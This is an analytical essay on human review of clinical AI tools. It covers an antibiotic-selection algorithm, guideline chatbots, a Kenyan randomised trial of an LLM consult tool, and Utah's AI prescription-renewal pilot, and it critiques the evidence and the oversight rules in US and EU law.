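Resistance affects two terms in the formula. The patient's own bacteria may already be resistant, which lowers p. C accounts for harm to future patients by favoring drugs in the World Health Organization's "Access" category. These are narrower antibiotics that are less likely to encourage resistance, and the United Nations wants them to make up 70% of antibiotic use. The algorithm does not estimate how much resistance a prescription would cause.

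To set the weights, 49 UK clinicians ranked fictional antibiotics that differed in these features. Each clinician took about nine minutes on average. The formula adds the weight of each desirable feature to the score. For each harm, it multiplies the size of the weight by the probability of avoiding the harm.

This example uses made-up weights of 2 for being specific to urinary infections, 1 for the Access category, 1 for a tablet form, 0.5 for an intravenous form and −2 for toxicity. It leaves out *C. difficile*, cost and last-resort status. Drug A is a narrow-spectrum tablet that is specific to urinary infections and in the Access category. Drug B is a broad-spectrum antibiotic available only in intravenous form.

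| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting on the bacteria | 80% | 95% |
| Avoiding toxicity | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Specific, Access, tablet | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Intravenous form, mildest illness | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility, mildest illness | 0.80 × 5.8 = 4.6 | 0.95 × 2.1 = 2.0 |

The algorithm would recommend A for a mildly ill patient. Severity runs from 0 to 3, and the formula multiplies the intravenous credit by e raised to the severity. At severity 2, B's score rises to 5.0, just enough to overtake A. At severity 3, B's score reaches 11.1, and the intravenous credit is so large that the choice among intravenous drugs depends mostly on which is most likely to work.

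The example also shows how a doctor could object. For the mildly ill patient, A would remain the preferred choice until its chance of working fell below about 34%, a threshold many doctors would find unacceptable. They could point to the weights responsible and ask for different ones. They couldn't do that with a neural network's recommendation or a colleague's unspoken habit of caution.

Only part of the algorithm is this open, though. The probabilities come from 15 models, each combining many decision trees, which nobody can follow by eye. Most of the models predict moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.8.

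Specialties also weight drug attributes differently. In the ranking exercise, infection specialists and general practitioners preferred drugs with tablet forms, while intensive care doctors preferred intravenous ones. Howard and colleagues treat this variation as a reason to let each hospital or specialty set its own weights. That makes sense for judging how sick the local patients are, but less sense for resistance, which spreads between wards and hospitals. If each department decides how much future patients count, a department that gives them little weight exposes patients elsewhere to the resistance its prescribing causes.

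### How the algorithm compared with doctors

Howard and colleagues tested the algorithm on past records of 336 emergency patients in Boston whose urine had grown bacteria. It chose a drug active against the bacteria for 83.6% of patients, compared with 79.5% for the doctors, a difference that was not significant. But its choice was both active and in the Access category for 75.6% of patients, compared with 11.9% for the doctors.

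This large gap is not a fair measure of how much better the algorithm is. The formula gives credit for Access drugs, so it is no surprise that the algorithm chose more of them. The doctors also had a harder task, since they did not yet know that the urine would grow bacteria, and almost half of the patients had no recorded diagnosis of urinary infection. They may have chosen broad drugs to cover other possible infections. The main results held among 112 patients who had that diagnosis and whose allergies were known, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

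The algorithm can't recommend giving no antibiotic, which is a more serious limit for stewardship. Its scores never fall below zero, and it assumes that the patient needs treatment. A third of the 336 patients had no recorded symptoms that suggested a urinary infection. Bacteria in the urine often need no treatment when they cause no symptoms, so the best choice for some of these patients may have been none of the 13 drugs.

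The University of Liverpool's *Algorithm supports doctors, helping tackle antimicrobial resistance* describes the recommendations as less likely to lead to resistance. This is a reasonable expectation, but the study measured the category of the drugs, not resistance. No clinician used the recommendations in the study, so it can't show how many of them clinicians would accept.

### Familiar information and trust

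The INSPIRE figure and the Liverpool weights both give clinicians something specific to dispute. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) examines what kind of information makes clinicians trust a prediction. The researchers showed 47 intensive care doctors in Israel three cases and a simulated system that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), which usually calls for prompt antibiotics.

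One group saw the ten measurements that most influenced the algorithm's output, though clinicians would not usually rely on them. Another saw the current values and normal ranges of the measurements clinicians normally use. The last group saw the same measurements as the second but had to type in the patient's values first, which made the display interactive.

The displays did not change how often doctors agreed with the predictions, but doctors reported less trust when they saw the algorithm's own measurements (p = 0.05). With about 16 doctors in each group, this is weak evidence. If it is right, it is rather worrying, because accurate information about the model lowered doctors' trust, while a table of familiar values raised it.

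Doctors who rated the system as more relevant and interactive also rated it as more trustworthy. Relevance and interactivity may not have caused the trust, because a doctor who simply liked the system could have rated it highly on every questionnaire. The experiment also can't show whether either kind of information would help doctors reject a wrong prediction, because every prediction in it was accurate.

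### Language models that look up the guideline

Some newer tools search the hospital's antibiotic guidelines and have a language model answer from the passages they find. This should reduce invented advice, and it gives the clinician a text to check the answer against.

*Improving Antimicrobial Prescribing Safety* (Waldock, 2025) describes a simulation of one such tool, Ask Eolas, with 60 NHS clinicians. The tool adds a red, amber or green risk rating and a confidence score to its answers. The published results cover 45 clinicians, and it is unclear whether they come from the same experiment. According to Eolas Medical's *AI in Healthcare*, researchers at a London teaching hospital randomly assigned each of these clinicians to use Ask Eolas, the company's ordinary guideline app or the hospital's PDF guidelines. Eolas Medical's *Infectious diseases and antimicrobial stewardship* reports that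 all 15 clinicians with Ask Eolas prescribed correctly, compared with 9 of 15 with the app and 7 of 15 with the PDFs. Eolas Medical sells both Ask Eolas and the app, and uses these results to promote them.

The difference between Ask Eolas and the PDFs is too large to be due to chance, but a perfect score from 15 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%. The experiment also mainly tested whether clinicians could find and apply the guideline. Clinicians using the PDFs gave wrong doses and durations because they misread complicated page layouts, and better search could well prevent such mistakes. It is much less clear what clinicians would do if the tool were wrong, because clinicians who copied its answers without checking them would apparently also have got a perfect score.

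AI tools that recommend antibiotics make mistakes. In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues tested a system limited to the guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals on 200 simulated questions graded by a language model and 66 questions written by people. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, which appears to describe the same system, reports accurate recommendations but also clinically relevant errors, and concludes that the system was not yet safe for routine use. The chatbot ran on gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for the hospital to run on its own computers, so a stronger model might do considerably better.

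Older results are even less useful for judging current models. AlGain and colleagues found six studies of language models in a search that ended in October 2024. In one, ChatGPT gave optimal advice for only about 35% of bloodstream infections. Leading models have improved greatly since then, but we still need to know whether clinicians notice the errors that remain. For a guideline tool, the most useful explanation is probably the guideline passage itself. It lets a clinician check a dose in seconds, though it can't show whether the tool has found the right passage for the patient.

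### What human review adds and what it costs

Clinicians can add information that the software lacks, such as an infection treated at another hospital. They do not always favor broader treatment and can also reject a drug that is too broad. In interviews for *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, acceptance of a German system's advice depended largely on whether it seemed plausible. One clinician called its suggestion of piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum combination, far-fetched as a first choice for newly admitted patients.

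The drawbacks of stewardship review depend on when it happens. Requiring approval before use can delay treatment until a reviewer responds, which is dangerous in sepsis, so hospitals often allow a first dose without approval. Review after treatment starts avoids this delay, but the patient may already have received a broad-spectrum antibiotic for two days. A prompt during ordering takes seconds, but leaves the decision with a doctor who may be in a hurry.

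Automation bias could also lead a team that sees mostly sensible recommendations to start approving them without checking. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* reports that 65 specialists' own choices agreed with an AI system's advice on bacteraemia in 87.8% of cases. The advice may have been good, but the specialists could see it when they made their choices, so some may simply have gone along with it.

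In INSPIRE, the more obvious problem was that doctors rejected prompts out of habit. They kept the extended-spectrum drug for 4,127 pneumonia patients after a prompt. If these patients had resistant bacteria as rarely as other low-risk patients, fewer than about 80 of them needed it. The true number may be higher, since doctors presumably rejected the prompt more often when something worried them. Even so, most of these patients probably did not need the extended-spectrum drug.

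This does not mean that hospitals should remove the override. Without it, up to about 80 patients might have started on a drug that did not work, and some could have died. The other 4,000 would have avoided unnecessary treatment, with a small benefit to each of them and to future patients. Which outcome is better depends on the value assigned to preventing resistance, which INSPIRE did not try to set.

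There is little evidence on how newer AI systems perform under this kind of review. Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, found 39 studies of AI for hospital infections, most of which tested the software on past records. None was a randomised trial, and few assessed whether staff adopted or trusted the software or whether patients benefited. The Taiwanese AI-ABX trial of antibiotic advice appears to have no published results.

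A sensible compromise would be to let doctors override a prompt immediately and have the stewardship team review each override the next day. The patient would get the first dose on time, and the team, which sees the hospital's resistance figures, would then consider whether to continue the broad drug. The workload looks manageable, since overrides for pneumonia and urinary infection in INSPIRE came to about 15 per hospital per month. The actual number would be somewhat higher because the trials counted only one admission per patient. The feedback reports already gave local teams information about responses to prompts, but no trial has compared routine follow-up of overrides with the prompt alone.

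## A language model supporting clinicians in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult comments on almost everything a clinician records during a visit, whereas stewardship prompts cover one kind of order. Penda Health, a private company, uses the tool in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in June, reports a randomised trial of the tool with more than 9,600 patients. It is one of the first trials of a language model to measure patient outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions.

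### What the tool reads and when it interrupts

The first version, introduced in February 2024, was a button that clinicians could click for advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones, then commented on their notes. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. But *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians tended to skip the button when a case seemed familiar. This is a serious gap in a safety tool, because clinicians who are wrong but confident see no reason to ask for help.

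The second version, which the trial tested, doesn't wait for a request:

1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another field.
2. The software removes the patient's identifying details and sends the record so far to GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
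4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it alone. After a change, the model checks again.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

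NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended a heart check, and she heard a murmur through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The reason given in the alert was useful because the officer could check it on the patient within a minute, without knowing how the model worked.

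### Reviewing a plan instead of supplying one

Like the stewardship prompts, AI Consult mainly checks for mistakes in a plan the clinician has already made, although the clinician decides whether each correction is right. If it misses a bad plan, the patient gets the treatment they would have got anyway, unless the green tick discouraged the clinician from checking again. A wrong warning can still make a good plan worse, but the clinician has their own plan to compare it with, as when clinicians decide before seeing advice.

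The model can also do harm when its output agrees with the clinician. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the first version of the model. The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of those (58%) at least some of it appeared in the final notes. The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the advice led to changes that reduced the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

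When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to correct an error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician follows an endorsement by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually requires a change. The two percentages therefore don't show that clinicians prefer bad advice. They do suggest that a reviewer's mistaken approval is especially hard to catch, since the clinician already believes the plan is right.

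### Warnings that clinicians left unresolved

Before the trial, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits. The approximate error rates below follow from the published reductions for March and April.

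| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) |

At first, the warnings made little difference. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, and ran the model silently for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings so that it could compare the two groups. In the early weeks, the rate was 35–40% in both.

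Penda responded with weekly coaching from respected colleagues, discussions of real cases where a warning had helped, and a personal score showing each clinician's rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also sped up the software during that month, and the red alerts had not appeared reliably early on.

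A score like this could also lead clinicians to write whatever clears the warning. The colours do seem to have tracked treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits left red for treatment, 54% of those left yellow and 34% of those left green. But a green tick did not rule out an error. Clinicians are also right to ignore some red warnings. One complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red warnings unresolved, which is not obviously a sign of good oversight.

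OpenAI funded the evaluation, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote it. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial

The trial ran from April to July 2025 and randomised clinical officers, not patients, because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Six Kenyan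 family physicians judged the outcomes and rated the quality of 2,000 records.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% (14) | 0.4% (17) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Higher rating for diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
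| Higher rating for completeness of notes | – | – | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Higher rating for treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 42% (61 of 145) | 46% (79 of 170) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Antimalarial drug without a positive test | 20% (6 of 30) | 24% (7 of 29) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |

Treatment plans received better ratings with AI. The odds ratio was 1.71, which means that if half of the plans without AI reached a given rating, about 63% would reach it with AI.

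The result for treatment failure is harder to interpret. NPR reports a 23% decrease with AI that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer. Before adjustment, the proportion of patients whose treatment failed was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. If officers with AI worked more often in clinics where treatment fails more often, a benefit would not show in the raw figures. Still, the evidence for a benefit is weak because the direction of the effect depends on the adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

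Antibiotic prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received an antibiotic with AI and 79% without. When an antibiotic was appropriate, the panel found a poor or unsafe prescription in 5 of 29 cases with AI and 14 of 48 without, too few cases to tell whether the groups differed. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI (95% interval 4 to 25 cents), more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. This wouldn't necessarily slow antibiotic resistance.

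The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. Since most of the alerts were good, the main failure seems to have been under-reliance, which a better model might not fix. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, so it may have underestimated how much the tool can help.

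The tool had probably also influenced the comparison group. The trial began four days after the earlier evaluation ended, and the first version had been available in all 16 clinics since 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had presumably used one version or the other. In the earlier evaluation, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. If officers in the comparison group had kept such habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

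### Better ratings without better outcomes

Treatment failure was rare, so the trial could only have detected a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. By the same sample size calculation, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients. Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

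Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the earlier evaluation, for example, physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most of those errors must have done no harm that a patient would notice within eight days, or were not really errors.

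Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. But if the tool were producing such benefits, clinicians using it should have found or treated more of these patients, and the trial shows no sign that they did. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without AI, and started treatment in 17% of those diagnosed, compared with 24%. Neither difference was significant. A longer follow-up would therefore probably not have shown much benefit for blood pressure.

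The patient outcome is also flawed because it partly depends on whether people come back. In the earlier evaluation, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who wants an antibiotic may be satisfied if given one, but may return and count as a failure if correctly refused.

The quality ratings may be the weakest part of the evidence. Reviewers saw the record but not the patient, and the trial's software let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into their notes, so a plan can look more thorough on paper without being better for the patient. Raters also disagreed a good deal. In the earlier evaluation, two physicians judging the same visit agreed on whether there was a treatment error only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and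 1 is perfect agreement).

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician examined and treated the same patients, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

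The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had improved care in 95% of visits. The physicians, however, found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia also showed no significant improvement in how often treatment matched the patient's condition.

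For 59 of the patients, academic doctors judged the same plans from the written records and found that the comments had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients found a reduction of 4 points, which was not significant. The difference came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, because the academics gave more credit for treating it. The sample is small, and the academics, who had more training, may have been right about some of the difference. Still, the result shows that reviewers who read only the record can find a much larger improvement than doctors who examined the patients.

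The health workers were also poor at telling the model's good suggestions from its bad ones. Of all the changes the model suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the health workers adopted. They knew that their plans would not affect treatment, so they may have taken less care than they would in practice.

The Kenyan ratings were based only on records, so they probably overstate the improvement in care by an unknown amount. In any case, treatment failure was so rare that a modest benefit would have been almost impossible to detect. A useful next step would be for physicians to re-examine a sample of Penda's patients, as they did in Nigeria. This would require hundreds of patients instead of 139,000 and would show whether the better-rated plans were better for the patients.

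## Prescription renewals in Utah and the legal duty of human review

AI Consult comments on a clinician's plan, but the clinician still writes the prescription. Utah is testing a system that may eventually renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic, an AI service, to renew any of about 190 medicines, most of them for long-term conditions. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

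State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah could allow the pilot because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Renewals look like an easy place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, but the patient's health may have changed since then.

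### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The state and the company signed their contract in October 2025, and the state published it as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
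2. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either authorises 30, 60 or 90 more days of treatment or escalates the case to a physician.
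5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI, and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In a 6 May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the list of drugs the AI can renew excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

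The last of these exclusions is doubtful. The agreement's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that patients need blood tests to use either safely.

### How physician review shrinks

| Phase | Patients, under the agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
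| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Physicians also decide the cases that the AI escalates in every phase.

The agreement counts 250 patients in total, but Medical Economics and Nonalgorithmic both describe 250 reviews for each group of drugs. The agreement sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, so under their version physicians would have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. In the second phase, the agreement requires physicians to review every case, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of only 10%.

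Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and no later account mentions a move to phase two. Judging from public accounts, a physician has approved every renewal so far. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

### What 97% agreement means

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of these escalations were overcautious.

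Doctronic publicly cites a higher figure of 97% agreement. Fierce Healthcare explains that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and that the 97% includes every case that either physician approved. The second review can only raise the figure, and two physicians who decided by tossing coins would be counted as agreeing with the AI 75% of the time.

The combined figure of 97% suggests that some of the first physicians' doubts were well founded, because it would have been about 99% if the second physicians had approved 91% of whatever they saw. A fairer method would also have sent a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician, who might have stopped some of them.

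Even genuine agreement is limited evidence of safety, because the reviewers were the company's own physicians and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, but didn't mention them, the AI and the physician would agree on a dangerous renewal. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues on the same problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If the physicians knew the AI's recommendation before they decided, automation bias may also explain some of the agreement.

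The figure can show that the AI usually reaches the same decision as these physicians from the same limited file. This is useful because an AI that misread guidelines or missed common drug interactions would probably have agreed with them less often.

In October, the radio station KUER published a later count, based on company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the state's results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, since many requests may have ended before the AI assessed them, for example because the drug was not on the list.

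Both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate was at least 2%. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

### Errors that 250 clean reviews could miss

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

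(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 250 = 1.2%

Dividing 3 by the number of cases is a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works well except for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula for those.

| Reviews with no serious error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. If a system made a serious error in one renewal in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that 250 reviewed renewals contained no serious errors.

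The top row matters because the medicines carry very different risks. If 2% of patients asked for a particular blood thinner, a review of 250 patients would include only about five who did, and so would provide almost no evidence about that drug. Counting 250 reviews for each class would help a lot, though a class can still combine aspirin with much riskier drugs.

These limits also assume that physicians notice every serious error. Physicians in the simulated sepsis ward stopped 83% of unsafe doses. If physicians noticed serious errors at that rate, the 1.2% limit would rise to 1.4%.

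The system may also change after the review. Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was overcautious. Physicians judged that these cases, about 9% of the total (31% of 28%), didn't need escalation, but a looser threshold could also let through similar cases that did. According to TechTarget, Mello warns of this kind of "scope creep" in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

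Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events, but the agreement requires it to report only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds goes to an emergency department, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The original prescriber may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

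In phase three, the monthly sample would catch few individual errors. If the system issued 10,000 renewals a month and physicians would have stopped 2% of them, 200 such renewals would go out. A sample of 5–10% would include about 10 to 20 of these, and they would be reviewed only after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions. The sample would be useful mainly because it could show a rise in the error rate.

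### The licensing board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven members signed a letter recommending its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The letter is dated 20 April 2026, which the state's reply confirms, although Perrone dates it to March.

The board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Smith, who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months.

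State officials refused the next day. They replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. A month later, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter at a public meeting that included members who had not signed it, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

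The state's answer is reasonable for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phase three, when most patients would get a renewal that no physician had seen. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor, which is not reassuring on this point. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

### Compared with a hurried human renewal

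The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a better argument in its May memo, which compared Doctronic with how renewals happen now rather than with a careful consultation. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives little attention to each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have. Utah pharmacists can supply up to 30 days of many medicines, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

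Refusing a renewal can also do harm. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and another that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Even if that is right, the pilot would have to show that its users would otherwise have gone without the drug.

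In the memo, the office acknowledges weak points in its comparison. It says there are few national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals. It also notes that a pharmacist meets the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most in long-term treatment.

The office's decision not to require access to patients' health records is less well supported. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit. One reason was that the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet the same memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposed requiring current laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Another reason was that physicians were reviewing every renewal,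 but they will stop doing so after phase one.

The comparison also undermines the state's earlier reply to the board. If busy clinicians barely glance at ordinary renewals before approving them, a physician working through a queue of AI renewals might do the same. The state can't argue that human review makes the pilot safe while using careless human review to make AI look acceptable, unless Doctronic's physicians review more carefully than others. The state could test this by giving independent physicians a mix of AI and ordinary renewals, with full records but without saying which are which. The five-month results include no such comparison.

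### What US law requires

The US exemption for decision support software dates from a 2016 statute. The exemption requires that the software advise health professionals, not patients, and that clinicians can independently review the basis of the advice. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its test results, and make clear which patient information is missing.

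The 2026 version relaxes one part of the 2022 version, under which the agency treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is narrow for prescribing, since there is often more than one reasonable drug.

The condition requires that a clinician be able to review the basis of the advice, even if no one does. Software could satisfy it with an explanation that clinicians open in only 9% of cases, as they did in the antibiotic switching experiment. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as the basis. A doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline and the patient's potassium level without knowing how the model reached it, and a post-hoc explanation may not show how the model reached it. The guideline and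 the potassium level are probably more useful for catching a bad prescription.

Doctronic fits the exemption poorly because it deals directly with patients and, in phase three, would send most authorisations to a pharmacy without giving any physician a recommendation to review. However, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, which leaves the details of human review to a contract between Doctronic and Utah.

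### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person doing the checking. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
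- stop the system

Prescribing software usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Article 26 of the Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply to such software yet. The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date they would start to apply to AI in medical devices, and amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move that date to 2 August 2028.

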